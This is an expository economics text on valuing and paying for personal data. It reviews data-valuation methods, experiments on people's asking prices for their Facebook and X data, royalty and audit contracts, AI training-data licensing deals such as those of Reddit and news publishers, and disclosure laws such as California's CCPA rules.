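In the two-user example, one user's data can reasonably be valued in several ways. At a correlation of 0.8, it adds $82 if the platform has no other data and $37.05 if the platform already has the other user's. An equal share of the total is $59.52. Anyone designing an algorithm to estimate data value has to choose between such figures, even when nothing about the data is uncertain.

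In *The Value of Data Records*, Galperti, Levkun and Perego (2022) show that a record's value can depend on other records even if the people concerned have nothing in common. They study platforms that decide how much to tell a seller about its customers. Suppose 100 buyers would pay up to $10 for a product and 300 would pay up to $20. Only the platform knows which buyers are which, and the product costs nothing to make. If the platform wants to maximise the seller's profit, it reveals everything. The seller then charges each buyer the most they will pay, so each record is worth $10 or $20, depending on the buyer.

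If the platform wants to save buyers money instead, it can group the 100 $10 buyers with 100 of the $20 buyers without telling the seller who is who. The seller would earn $2,000 from this group at a price of either $10 or $20, and is assumed to choose the price the platform prefers. At $10, the $10 buyers save nothing, but each makes it possible for one $20 buyer to save $10. Galperti and colleagues therefore value a $10 buyer's record at $10 and a $20 buyer's at zero, since the platform already has more $20 buyers than it can help.

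These values reverse if there are 300 $10 buyers and 100 $20 buyers. The seller would then charge everyone $10 without any help from the platform. Another $10 buyer's record would add nothing, while another $20 buyer's record would add the $10 that buyer saves. More generally, a type of record never becomes more valuable to a platform as that type's share of the database grows.

This matters when deciding how much to pay people for their data. If a court ordered the platform in the 100-and-300 example to pay buyers according to the savings it made on their own purchases, the $10 buyers would get nothing, even though their records made all the savings possible. Galperti and colleagues offer their data values as a benchmark for judging such payments, but leave open whether a court should follow it.

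The assumption that the platform knows v therefore needs qualifying. When a platform writes its terms of service, it may not yet know who will accept them or how it will later use the data, and the value of a user's record depends on both. In the running example, v is best understood as the value one user's data adds to everything else the platform has.

### Secrecy and externalities together

Low pay in these models does not require secrecy, but a platform in a market with data externalities can have important private information, such as how much other people's data already reveals about a user. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the market can still be inefficient if neither side knows how users' data are correlated when the platform makes its offers. If only the platform knows, it knows something about the user's own cost of sharing that the user doesn't, as in the common-values problem.

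Suppose the two $80 users think r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8, while the platform knows which it is. Their cost of sharing, c, is $40 in the first case and $22.02 in the second. If the platform had to publish r, it would pay these amounts. If r stays secret and the platform makes the same offer in both cases, users will accept $31.01. Compared with publishing r, each user then gets $8.99 less when the two have nothing in common and $8.99 more when they are similar, so average pay doesn't change.

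Users who don't know about the externality may hold out for more. If r is 0.8 but they assume that other people's data reveals nothing about them, they will refuse anything below $40. Explaining the externality would lower their minimum price to $22.02, and therefore lower their pay.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to the case where the platform also doesn't know how much each user values privacy. Users then keep an information rent, but the externality remains because the platform can still use data from people who accept to learn about people who refuse.

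If users can name their prices, secrecy about v matters again, but each user needs to know how much their own data would add to the platform's earnings. Suppose a regulator made the platform in the two-user example publish its average earnings of $59.52 per user. If one user had already agreed to sell, the other would lose the sale by asking for $59.52, because the second user's data would add only $37.05.

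## Do users ask for more when told what their data earns?

In the running example, a user who knows v still has no reason to refuse $20. Secrecy keeps pay low only if real users, unlike this one, hold out for more once they know what their data earns. Researchers have tested this by asking people to price their data and then changing what they know about the buyer.

### Getting an honest price

Sellers have a reason to ask for more than they would accept. Most of these experiments remove that reason with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, proposed in 1964. Participants state the lowest payment they would accept, and a computer draws a payment at random. If the draw is above the stated price, they hand over the data and receive the amount drawn. Otherwise they keep the data and get nothing.

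Suppose sharing costs someone $20. If they ask for $30 and the computer draws $25, they miss a gain of $5. If they ask for $15 and the computer draws $17, they sell at a loss of $3. Their best answer is $20, however much the buyer expects to earn. Raising their price after learning what the data earns therefore doesn't help them bargain, so people who do it must have some other reason.

### Telling people what Facebook earns

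The most direct test is *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data* (2022), in which Collis, Moehring and colleagues used this mechanism to buy complete copies of people's Facebook data, including photos and private messages. One sample was 4,149 people whom the polling company YouGov selected to match the US internet population. The other was 652 members of the Data Dividend Project, an advocacy group started by former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. The draw selected 18 participants to sell, and 14 of them uploaded their files and were paid.

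The median price in the YouGov sample was $750, but few people named a price near it. Many asked for less than $250, and about a quarter asked for $10,000 or more, which Collis and colleagues interpret as unwillingness to sell.

Participants then received one of two pieces of news, chosen at random. Some learned that Facebook expected to earn about $400 per North American user over the next three years. Others learned that users affected by a privacy lawsuit against Facebook had received $400 each. The revenue figure is information about v, although revenue overstates what one user's data adds to profit. The settlement figure is more relevant to c, since it is compensation for misuse.

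After the news, 28.6% of the YouGov sample changed their price, including 53% of those who had first asked for less than $400. Slightly more of these low bidders changed their price after news about the settlement (55%) than after news about revenue (49%). In a separate check, 251 people could revise their prices without receiving any news, and only six did, so the news must have caused most of the changes.

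Almost all the changes were increases. Collis and colleagues put the share at 98.2%, but their introduction applies this figure to everyone who revised, while their results section applies it only to those who started below $400. Their other figures imply that about 13% of people who started at $400 or more also revised, so the two definitions could give different shares. However, the distribution of prices above $400 barely changed, so it is unlikely that many people made large cuts. Members of the Data Dividend Project started with a higher median of $1,000 but responded similarly. Of these members, 29.4% revised, all upwards, so evidently many of them had not known what their data earned, despite their interest in data dividends.

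Women, Black participants and people on lower incomes initially asked for less. The median price was $558 for women and $1,000 for men, and $500 for Black participants and $1,000 for White participants. The table shows the gaps in typical prices after adjusting for age, Facebook use, attitudes to privacy and the other characteristics listed.

| Group | Price before the news | Price after the news |
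|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 35% lower | 30% lower |
| Black participants, compared with others | 35% lower | 30% lower |
| Income above $50,000, compared with below | 91% higher | 73% higher |

The gaps narrowed largely because the news led people who had asked for low prices to raise them, and the groups with lower medians had more such people. But most of each gap remained. The gap between men and women is also hard to explain by differences in v, since Collis and colleagues point to evidence that advertisers pay more to reach women.

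Learning how exposed their data already is can lead users to ask for less. Collis, Sen and Wu (2022), in *Demand for Privacy from Data Brokers*, gave some participants personalised information about this exposure. About 25% of them revised their valuations, compared with 15–16% of the control group, and the information led to downward revisions. People may have decided that they had less privacy left to sell, as users do in the models of data externalities.

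### Telling people that the buyer will profit

In several experiments, participants learn only that somebody will use their data commercially. For *How Much is Location Privacy Worth?* (2005), Danezis, Lewis and Anderson invited all 277 computer science undergraduates at Cambridge to bid for places in a study that would track their phones for 28 days. The lowest bidders would get in, and each would receive the amount of the lowest losing bid. Under that rule, it is best to bid the lowest amount one would accept, as many of the students would have known from their course on auctions. The students didn't know that the tracking study was fictitious.

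The median of the 74 bids was £10. Ten days later, the researchers emailed the bidders to say that there might be commercial interest in the data. Of the 53 who replied, 31 kept their bid, 16 asked for more, 2 withdrew and 4 wanted further details. The median rose to £20 among the 47 still willing to take part, but about two thirds of them had kept their original bid, so the typical student did not double their price.

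In a larger follow-up, researchers asked more than 1,200 people in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany, Greece and Slovakia to bid to take part in a similar fictitious study. Kumpošt and Matyáš, two of the researchers, report a median bid of €43 for a month of academic use and about twice as much for commercial use. Extending the commercial study from a month to a year only doubled the median again. According to *A Study on The Value of Location Privacy*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by another team member, these comparisons include only people who bid in all three rounds. They therefore leave out anyone who refused commercial use at any price.

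Participants may have been pricing how much they disliked each use of their data, rather than the profit it would earn. Kumpošt and Matyáš also describe a second experiment, in which people priced two weeks of records about their email and instant messages. They were less willing to share the records for commercial purposes than for academic ones, and least willing to share them to help a government improve its tools for tracking terrorists, even though the government would not profit from that work.

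In *Towards a value theory for personal data*, Spiekermann and Korunovska (2017) argue that awareness of a market affects how much people value their data more than privacy worries do. They asked 1,269 Facebook users to imagine that Mark Zuckerberg was closing the site and deleting everything on it. Some could pay to save their data. Others were also told that a trustworthy company wanted to buy it, and that paying would save the data and prevent the sale. The median offer was €0 in the first group and €5 in the second, while the share unwilling to pay anything was about 64% in the first and 40% in the second.

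Worries about what companies would do with the data explained only a small part of the difference. But people in the second group were paying for two things, so they might have offered more even if the existence of a market had not changed how much they thought the data was worth. The payments were also hypothetical, and the participants, 69% of them men, came through a technology news site.

In another version, closer to a data dividend, Facebook would sell the data regardless of what users did, and users could claim a share of the proceeds. More than half asked for nothing, while a quarter asked for over €3,750. Many people in both groups left angry comments, so asking for nothing may have been a protest rather than a valuation.

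In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, Wu (2025) tried to separate the effect of the buyer's profit from other things people might dislike about a sale. The 1,188 participants took a personality test and could sell the results, with their names attached, to other people in the study. They chose the lowest price they would accept from a list of prices from $0.01 to $2.99, or refused every price. Each participant made this choice under four sets of conditions in a random order, and one of the choices took effect.

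When the data would go to one recipient and resale wasn't mentioned, 21% of participants refused to sell at any price. When participants learned that the recipient could profit by selling the data to a third party, about 40% refused, and the rest asked for $0.39 more. When 30 people would see the data but nobody was said to profit from it, 29% refused and prices rose by only $0.10, so exposure to more people explains little of the effect. Fear of outsiders also explains little of it, because people became less willing to sell even when the third party was another participant in the study.

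However, much of this reaction appeared only after participants had seen several sets of conditions. In their first choices, being told of the recipient's profit still increased refusals, but by less, and raised prices by about a cent, which is indistinguishable from no change. Participants who see data sold both with and without a profit for the recipient may notice a difference they would otherwise have ignored.

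Experiments that compare separate groups of people give similar results. Collis and colleagues told some of 500 additional participants that their Facebook data would be used for research and others that it would be used commercially, and found no significant difference in price. Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, asked 1,250 Americans to price their data from X (formerly Twitter). The share willing to sell was 5.5 percentage points lower for companies than for university researchers, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who would sell to companies asked for slightly less, if anything. However, the companies were small or medium-sized, and people might react differently to a large platform.

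Users normally see one set of terms, with no non-commercial version beside it, so the comparisons between groups probably better reflect how they behave now. A law that suddenly revealed a familiar platform's earnings would be more like the before-and-after experiments.

### What a higher price could mean

People who ask for more might have revised their estimate of what they lose by sharing their data. They might also object to someone else making most of the money, or just adopt whatever figure they have heard.

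The increase in the Facebook experiment looks partly like the last of these, which psychologists call anchoring. The share of people asking for at least $400 rose from 60.9% to 70.1%, mostly because the share asking for exactly $400 rose from 0.9% to 7.3%. Collis and colleagues reply that an anchor should also pull high prices down, which did not happen. This is a reasonable objection, but someone who asks for $10,000 because they do not want to sell has little reason to respond to any figure. People may also treat $400 as a going rate that they should not undercut, which would affect only those who would otherwise have asked for less.

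Giving people a different figure would help to settle this. If people who asked for $200 raised their price after hearing a number unrelated to data, anchoring would explain the result. If they lowered it after hearing that Facebook earned only $20 per user, they would seem to be treating earnings as information about what their data is worth. Collis and colleagues report similar results with other dollar amounts in a pilot study but do not say which amounts. In an earlier experiment with another 1,250 people, Alizadeh and Gilardi found that raising the range of possible payments from $0.25–$1 to $1–$1.75 had no significant effect on asking prices. This result counts against anchoring, though the difference between the ranges was small.

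Objections to the buyer's profit don't explain the Facebook result well, because the buyers were university researchers who would not receive the $400. They explain Wu's experiment better, because the recipient there did stand to profit. Wu suggests that participants may have wanted a fair share, considered the profit unethical or felt that they still owned the data. An experimenter could test the wish for a fair share by varying the size of the profit, or giving it to charity, while keeping the use of the data the same. Participants who cared only about how their data was used would ask for the same price each time.

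Testing for a change in expected harm requires the reverse, keeping the profit fixed and changing how the data is used. As in the common-values model, a user could infer from high earnings that the use is harmful. One participant in the Facebook experiment reasoned that the company "must be using my data for a lot of purposes" if it was worth so much. If people draw this inference, they should raise their asking price more when the company makes its profit by charging them higher prices than when it makes the same profit by fixing software faults.

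*Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2020) uses a two-stage experiment and a statistical model to separate people's taste for privacy from the money they expect to lose by revealing something. The taste alone was worth $0 to $5 per demographic detail, depending on the person. Telling people what their data earns should affect the expected loss more than the taste, so the same method could show whether they revise their estimate of harm. People can price such losses sensibly when they know the risk. In an experiment described in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data, and the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum.

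All these tests would have to account for how unstable users' asking prices are. In *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2010) found that people put markedly different values on their data depending on the order in which they considered the offers.

The explanation matters because the same price increase can affect users very differently. Suppose news about v leads everyone in the running example to ask for $50 instead of $20. The platform then pays $50 whenever v is above $50, which is half the time. If sharing still costs users only $20, they gain $15 on average, the platform gains $12.50, and $4.50 of the original $32 surplus is lost. But if users have correctly discovered that sharing costs them $50, they only break even. That is still better than before the news, when they would have accepted $20 four times in five and lost $24 on average.

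### Whether platforms would pay more

A platform does not have to pay what users ask. In the Facebook experiment, the median asking price before participants learned what their data earned was $750, nearly twice the revenue Facebook expected to earn from a user in three years. The two figures measure different things, because participants were selling a copy of years of past records, while Facebook was forecasting revenue from continued use of its service. Still, a buyer who valued each copy at $400 would have found most participants' prices too high.

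The news would have left this buyer worse off. At $399, it could have bought from 39.1% of people before the news and 29.9% afterwards, a loss of about a quarter of its sellers. At $400, it would have lost few of them, because so many people now asked for exactly that amount, but it would have made no profit. Higher asking prices would therefore have raised pay only if the buyer had been offering much less than $400 and needed the people who now refused.

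Buyers may also find cheaper sellers. Alizadeh and Gilardi report that more than 64% of their participants priced their X data between $0.25 and $2, far below the $5 to $10 that researchers had typically offered. Participants knew roughly the range of payments to expect and never had to hand over the data, so these prices may be too low. But a platform that could learn enough from the cheapest sellers would have little reason to pay the rest.

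Most platforms offer services, not cash, in exchange for data, and people seem to ask for less when they are not offered cash. In The European's *How do consumers value their data?*, INSEAD researchers report that people demanded more for their data when offered money than when offered goods. Cash experiments may therefore overstate what users would demand from a platform that offered a better service. Participants in these experiments could also turn down every payment and keep their Facebook or X accounts. That is rarely possible when the platform itself is the buyer, so someone who asks researchers for $750 may keep giving Facebook the same data for nothing.

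## Can pay be tied to what the data earns?

Users who cannot judge an offer in advance could instead ask for a royalty, a share of what their data later earns. Inventors often license patents this way, and *The Licensing of Patents under Asymmetric Information* (Beggs, 1992) explains why with a model that closely fits data platforms. In this model, the company that wants the licence knows what the patent is worth and makes the inventor a single offer. An inventor offered a low fixed fee may suspect that the patent is worth far more. As Burkart and Lee describe the result, the company can remove this suspicion by offering a royalty, because the inventor then shares in the gains if the patent proves valuable.

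### Why a royalty drives out flat fees

In the earlier case, the user loses half of what the platform earns from their data, so c = v/2, and only the platform knows v. A royalty of one half pays the user $30 if the data earns $60 and $5 if it earns $10. This exactly covers their loss each time, so they can accept without knowing anything about v. The platform keeps the other half, so every platform wants to buy. The surplus averages the full $25, compared with $22.22 when platforms could offer only a single flat fee.

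Flat fees cannot survive alongside this royalty. A flat fee of p saves the platform money only if p is less than v/2, so a user who receives such an offer can infer that v is above 2p. Among those platforms, v averages p + $50 and c averages half of that. The user should therefore refuse unless

p ≥ p/2 + $25,

which means that p must be at least $50. The earlier fee of $33.33, for example, would now come only from platforms with v above $66.67, and their users would lose $41.67 on average by sharing. At $50, the only platform left is the one with v at $100, which would pay $50 under the royalty anyway.

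Users whose data is worth more than $66.67 do better than before, and those whose data is worth between $33.33 and $66.67 do worse. A user whose data is worth $100 now gets $50 instead of $33.33, while one whose data is worth $40 gets $20 instead of $33.33. Users whose data is worth less than $33.33 can now sell it, but the royalty only covers their loss. On average, users still only break even, and platforms keep the whole gain, because the platform makes the offer and has no reason to set the rate above one half.

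A user who could set the rate would do far better. In the running example, where c is always $20, the user could ask for $20 plus 99% of anything the data earns above that. Every platform with v above $20 would agree, and on average the user would gain $31.68 of the $32 surplus. Without a way to check earnings, the user would set a price of $60 and gain only $16 on average. Checking what the data earned is therefore nearly as good as knowing v in advance, but only for users who can set the terms.

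Royalties don't help when c is fixed and the platform makes the offer, because a flat $20 payment already completes every worthwhile trade. A law requiring royalties would do slight harm here. Users would accept a 40% royalty, which pays $20 on average, but platforms with v below $20 would then take the data too, and the surplus would fall from $32 to $30.

### Contracts for less tidy cases

The royalty of one half works because the user's loss is exactly half of v. When the loss depends on v in some other known way, Burkart and Lee propose a fee with a penalty. The platform states its v, pays the user the loss that corresponds to that figure, and hands over any earnings above the stated v. If c is v/2, a platform whose v is $80 could claim $60 and pay only $30 at first, but it would then owe another $20, for a total of $50 instead of the $40 it would have paid by telling the truth. A truthful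 platform never pays the penalty and keeps the full surplus.

Burkart and Lee find similar terms in other industries. Under a "20-against-20" contract, a film star gets $20 million or 20% of the film's gross revenue, whichever is larger, so the percentage matters only once revenue passes $100 million. An "anti-embarrassment" clause pays the seller of an asset extra if the buyer soon resells it for more. Such a clause could suit data that passes through brokers, because a resale has a price that both sides can look up.

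Users can't tell from any of these contracts how a platform will use their data. In the earlier example, where half of platforms use data harmlessly and the other half cause a loss of v/2, users who can't tell them apart would accept a 25% royalty, and every trade would go ahead. But if a user's data earned $100, the user would receive $25 whether the platform caused a $50 loss or no loss.

A royalty can also discourage a platform from making good use of the data. Suppose the platform could spend $30 on analysis that would add $50 to revenue. If it owes half of all revenue to users, it keeps only $25 of the increase and won't do the analysis. A royalty on profit avoids this problem but requires the platform to report its costs as well. *Drafting of Royalty Clauses*, a guide for licence drafters, explains that allowing deductions turns a royalty on revenue into a royalty on profit, and lists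 storage, transport and insurance among the common deductions. A platform's main costs would include engineers and data centres that serve many purposes, which gives it far more room to choose a figure that suits it.

### Checking the accounts

Under a royalty of one half, the platform saves 50 cents for every dollar of earnings it hides. Occasional audits can prevent this if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a platform that is caught must pay what it owes plus a fine of twice that amount. Hiding $40 of earnings saves $20, but the platform pays $60 if an auditor finds out. An audit rate of just over one in three is then enough to make hiding earnings unprofitable on average.

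If large fines are impossible, someone may have to check every royalty, and the cost can outweigh the benefit. Suppose each check costs the platform $5 per user, and it can avoid the check by paying a flat fee. A platform with v above $80 then chooses the flat fee of $45, which equals the average loss of its users. A platform with v between $10 and $80 pays the royalty and the $5 check, and one with v below $10 buys nothing. The surplus averages $21.25, less than the $22.22 from a single flat fee without royalties.

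More trades go ahead than under the single flat fee, but the extra trades are small and add less than the auditors cost. Platforms with a modest v still prefer the audited royalty, because otherwise they would pay the same fee as platforms with much more valuable data. In this example, offering an audited royalty lowers the total whenever a check costs between $3.33 and $16.67 per user.

One audit of a large platform could cover millions of users, so the cost per user might be tiny. But an audit of the accounts would establish only the platform's total earnings. A royalty for one user also requires an estimate of how much of that total is due to their data.

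### Dividing the total among users

The simplest estimate is the leave-one-out value, the difference in results with and without one person's data. In the earlier example of two users whose tastes have a correlation of 0.8, this is $37.05 for each. Paying each user that amount would distribute only $74.10 of the $119.05 the platform earns, because neither is paid for the information their data has in common.

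The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a person's contribution over every order in which people could have joined. The first of the two users to join adds $82 and the second adds $37.05, so each gets the average, about $59.52, and the payments add up to the total. When datasets complement each other, leave-one-out values add up to too much instead of too little. If two halves of a dataset are worthless apart and earn $100 together, each half has a leave-one-out value of $100, which makes the total twice what there is to share. The Shapley value of each half is $50. Shapley values are hard to compute, however, because an exact figure for 20 people involves more than a million combinations of data, and in machine learning each one could mean training another model.

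Someone must also decide how much revenue to divide. *TripleWin* (2025), a proposal for pricing data and AI models together, uses Shapley values to measure each dataset's contribution. A developer trains a model once but may sell it many times, so the proposal first converts the revenue from all buyers into the equivalent of a single sale. This keeps payments for data from growing just because the model has more buyers. Users who expected a share of all the revenue from their data might reasonably object.

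*From Fairness to Truthfulness* shows that both methods cause trouble when they are used to set prices and sellers report their own costs. For example, suppose a developer needs one record, worth $100 to it, and Ana and Ben have identical copies. Supplying the record would cost Ana $20 and Ben $30, but only they know this. The developer buys from whoever reports the lower cost.

The leave-one-out value of Ana's copy is zero, because the developer could have used Ben's. If she reports her cost honestly, she supplies the record, receives nothing and loses $20, so she is better off claiming a cost above $30 and leaving the sale to Ben. Shapley values credit Ana and Ben with $50 each, because the copies are interchangeable. Ana again gains by exaggerating her cost, since Ben then supplies the record and she still collects her $50.

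*From Fairness to Truthfulness* recommends the Myerson payment instead. Ana would receive $30, the most she could have claimed without losing the sale. She would still receive $30 if she claimed $25, and nothing if she claimed $35, so she has no reason to lie. This is the smallest payment that makes sellers honest and willing to take part. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which is based on how much a seller's presence benefits everyone else, also gives Ana $30. The two payments are always the same when nothing restricts how much data the developer can take from each seller.

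The proof assumes that everyone knows how much the data improves the buyer's model. If the developer could claim that the record was worth only $25, the rule would pay Ana $25. The Myerson payment therefore deals with secrecy about c but still depends on the platform being honest about v.

### How well buyers know the value

Buyers may not know v very accurately either, especially before they have the data. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) studies a buyer who wants to estimate a quantity from samples, while each seller privately knows how noisy its samples are and what they cost to supply. If the buyer could observe the noise, it could hold an auction in which it multiplies each seller's price per sample by the variance of the noise, buys from the seller with the lowest score, and pays the price at which the winner would have tied with the runner-up.

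Suppose one seller asks for $2 per sample with a variance of 3, and another asks for $5 with a variance of 2. Their scores are 6 and 10, so the first seller wins and receives $3.33 per sample. If the buyer cares enough about accuracy to take 30 samples, it pays $100, and a seller whose true cost is $2 per sample makes $40. But if the buyer has to take the seller's word about quality, the seller can claim a variance of 1.5. The buyer then still pays $100, but for 15 samples at $6.67 each. The seller makes $70, and the buyer's error variance is twice as large.

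Hu and colleagues add a statistical test of the delivered data, and the buyer cancels the contract if the quality is clearly worse than the seller claimed. They prove that sellers can then do little better than report almost truthfully, and that the remaining distortion disappears as the sample grows. The test works because noise shows up in the data itself, whereas a user paid a royalty has no such evidence of what the platform earned.

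Even perfectly accurate data is worth different amounts to different buyers. Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing*, point out that New York Times articles add less to an AI system that already has similar newspapers. The value also depends on what the buyer wants to learn. In one of their examples, a seller has two measurements, and a buyer wants to predict the sum of two unknown quantities. The average of the measurements reduces the variance of the prediction from 2 to about 0.12, while the difference between them doesn't reduce it. Only the buyer knows some of what determines the data's value. *Selling Training Data* (2026) models a seller who cannot see what data the buyer already holds, and identifies cases in which the seller can do no better than post one price.

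A platform can measure the average value of data it already has by ignoring personal data for a random group of users and comparing revenue with that from other users, but it cannot run that test on data it hasn't bought. AI developers can train small models on samples and extrapolate, though it is unclear how well such estimates carry over to other kinds of data and more complex tasks. Sellers may also be reluctant to provide detailed samples, since a buyer who learns enough from them has less reason to pay for the rest. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists reliable valuation before purchase as an open problem.

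The usual assumption that the platform knows v exactly is therefore too strong for many new uses of data. The platform's uncertainty can make trade easier. If c is v/2 and the platform must also commit before it learns v, it expects to earn $50 and the user expects to lose $25. A flat fee of $25 then allows every trade to happen without a royalty or an audit.

### What AI companies pay for data

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported deals from 2016 to 2025 in which companies obtained data, mostly for AI. The amount was not public in 57 of them. The public amounts totaled about $677 million, using the low end of any reported range. Only six deals included any mention of sharing revenue with the people who made the material. One of the six, a deal with the publisher HarperCollins, had a stated figure of $2,500 per book, a fixed sum that is closer to a flat fee than to a royalty.

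The sample leans towards large, English-language and American deals, and companies keep many other deals private, so these proportions may not hold for the whole market. Jia and colleagues also report no sign of royalties that rise with use or revenue in the news deals they discuss, such as News Corp's agreement with OpenAI for about $250 million over five years.

Jia and colleagues write that the discussion site Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it on to the volunteers who wrote the posts. But 404 Media reported that, according to the company's filing, this was the minimum its contracts would bring in over the following two to three years, not money it had already received. Google's licence accounted for $60 million a year. Divided among the 130 million people who used Reddit daily in 2026, this would be about 46 cents each per year, so even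 a 50% royalty would have paid the typical user very little.

Reddit earns far more from advertising than from data licences. Advertising brought in $847 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026). Investors still had high hopes for the licences. Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new ones with its results for the second quarter of 2026, even though sales had risen 61% (*Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, The Straits Times, 2026). Outsiders evidently find it hard to judge what such data will earn, and Reddit's users are no better placed.

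Jia and colleagues blame the lack of revenue sharing on weak bargaining power, one-off prices and the loss of records showing who made what. Judging by the models, flat fees may also have less troubling causes. The buyer may know no more about v than the seller does, or the seller's loss may not depend on v. For instance, a publisher can sell the same archive several times. The Associated Press had licensed its work to OpenAI and Google before it became the first news publisher that Anthropic paid (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Condé Nast signed with OpenAI in 2024 and now has a multi-year deal with Meta too (Davies 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

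But publishers may lose readers when a chatbot summarises their articles, and they probably lose more when the summaries are more useful. In that case c rises with v, and a royalty should help. Counting how often a chatbot draws on an article in its answers is also easier than measuring what the article contributed to training. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals, says that training is becoming a smaller part of them.

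A deal of this newer kind is the closest thing to a royalty so far. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which represents publishers, for its AI search engine Scout. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays one revenue-based fee for everything in the collective. Publishers receive money according to how Scout uses their work. The collective's rules divide the fee, so nobody has to calculate what each article adds to Yahoo's earnings. The collective's co-founder declined to say how much Yahoo pays, so outsiders cannot compare the amount with a flat fee.

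Publishers who dislike an offer can also go to court. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists Canadian publishers suing Anthropic and American newspapers suing the browser company Brave Software. Most users cannot make a similar threat, because they gave the platform broad rights to reuse their posts when they accepted its terms of service.

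## What disclosure rules, ownership rights and bans do to the split

If secrecy keeps pay low, the obvious remedy is a law that makes platforms reveal v, the value of the data to them. California has such a law for businesses that reward people for their data, and two US senators proposed a broader one in 2019. Other laws don't require disclosure. Some change what users can refuse, and others forbid companies to sell data at all.

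### Making companies estimate the value

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business that offers a payment, discount or better service in exchange for personal data must first give customers a notice with a good-faith estimate of what the customer's data is worth and an explanation of how the business calculated it. A business that cannot produce an estimate may not offer a different price or service. Any difference must also be "reasonably related" to the data's value. For example, if a music service has a free version and a $5-a-month version, and only paying customers can stop it selling their data, this is unlawful unless the $5 is reasonably related to what the data is worth to the business.

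A platform that gives everyone the same free service has no price difference to explain, so the rule probably doesn't cover the most common kind of data deal. It also lets businesses choose how to calculate the figure, using the marginal or average value of a customer's data, revenue, profit or any other reasonably reliable method. In the earlier example of two users whose tastes have a correlation of 0.8, the marginal value is $37.05 and the average is $59.52, and the rule allows either. A business may even start from what its discounts cost, in which case customers learn little new from the estimate.

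California has enforced the rule at least occasionally. Mondaq's *CCPA Enforcement Priorities Include Loyalty and Rewards Programs* describes a grocery chain that added the missing notice after a warning from the state's attorney general. In January 2022, the attorney general sent notices to major companies in retail, travel, food and home improvement, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Consumer Privacy Notices Issued for Loyalty Programs* (2022). They had 30 days to comply, and Serrato's *How Much is Your Data Worth?* explains that complying included estimating the value of the data. Nobody seems to have counted how many businesses now publish an estimate, or checked whether the estimates are accurate. Law360 reports that Virginia and Colorado declined to copy California's restriction, which many businesses feared would damage loyalty programmes.

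Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley's DASHBOARD Act would have required disclosure whether or not a company offered a discount. It would have covered companies that earn a material amount from data and have more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. Every 90 days, they would have had to tell users what data they collected, how they used it and what it was worth, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Paradise by the DASHBOARD Act?*. The Securities and Exchange Commission would have developed methods for calculating the value and received annual reports on the total, according to *Warner & Hawley Introduce Bill to Force Social Media Companies to Disclose* (2019), from Warner's office. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2021.

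Because v measures the platform's gain rather than the user's loss, disclosing it would not show users "how much these 'free' services actually cost", as Hawley said the bill would.

On the secrecy view, a notice stating v would lead users to ask for more. The Facebook experiment suggests that some would, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center considers the evidence inconclusive on whether consumers undervalue their data. On the bargaining-power view, the notice changes nothing as long as the platform makes the offer. If a user or data union names the price instead, the notice could be worth $16 on average to them, but only if it states the individual user's v. If the platform publishes only the average, a user who already knows it is $50 learns nothing and still asks for $60.

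If the platform's secret concerns harm to the user, the list of uses would help more than the dollar figure. Users who knew that the platform used their data harmlessly could accept almost any payment, while those who knew that it would cost them half of v should refuse less than $33.33. According to *The Loyalty Trap* (2025), for example, companies use loyalty programmes to learn how much each customer is willing to pay, so a customer who joins for the discounts may later face higher prices. In models where externalities make data cheap, the notice has no effect on pay because users already know what their data earns.

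Publishing v might be more useful to regulators. Warner hoped it would help antitrust enforcers, and a regulator could also use it to set a minimum payment. If every platform in the running example had to pay at least half of v, those with v between $20 and $40 would still pay $20, and those with a higher v would pay half of it. Every worthwhile trade would go ahead, and the user would gain $9 of the $32 surplus on average. That gain comes from the minimum payment, so the user would get it even without seeing v.

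### Unrestricted sale, a ban or a market

Dworczak and colleagues compare three sets of rules for a seller that can pass its customers' records to a third party, such as an advertiser. Under unrestricted sale, which they call data anarchy, nobody can enforce a promise of privacy, so the seller sells every record. A ban forbids the sale of records. In a data market, promises are enforceable, and the seller can offer a private version of its product alongside a cheaper version that allows the seller to sell the customer's record.

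In this model, only the consumer has private information. The seller doesn't know how much a particular customer would pay for the product, and the third party learns only what the record reveals. The model therefore cannot show whether a platform pays users less when only it knows what their data is worth. It shows how the rules would work if consumers understood what would happen to their data.

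The results depend on what Dworczak and colleagues call the privacy beta. They write a customer's loss from each unit of data use as

ℓ = α + βθ,

where θ is the most the customer would pay for the product. The privacy beta, β, is positive if people who value the product more also lose more from data use, as they might if the third party used the record to charge keen customers higher prices. It is negative if they lose less. This could happen if advertisements led keen customers to other things they needed, or if data use gave poorer customers, who would pay less for the product, worse terms on loans.

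The sign of β also determines how detailed the records can be. The third party wants to target the keenest customers hardest. If β is positive, these customers need the largest discount to accept being targeted, but customers who mind less would then take the same discount. The seller therefore gives everyone whose data it sells the same record. If β is negative, the keenest customers mind least, and each record can show exactly how much its customer values the product.

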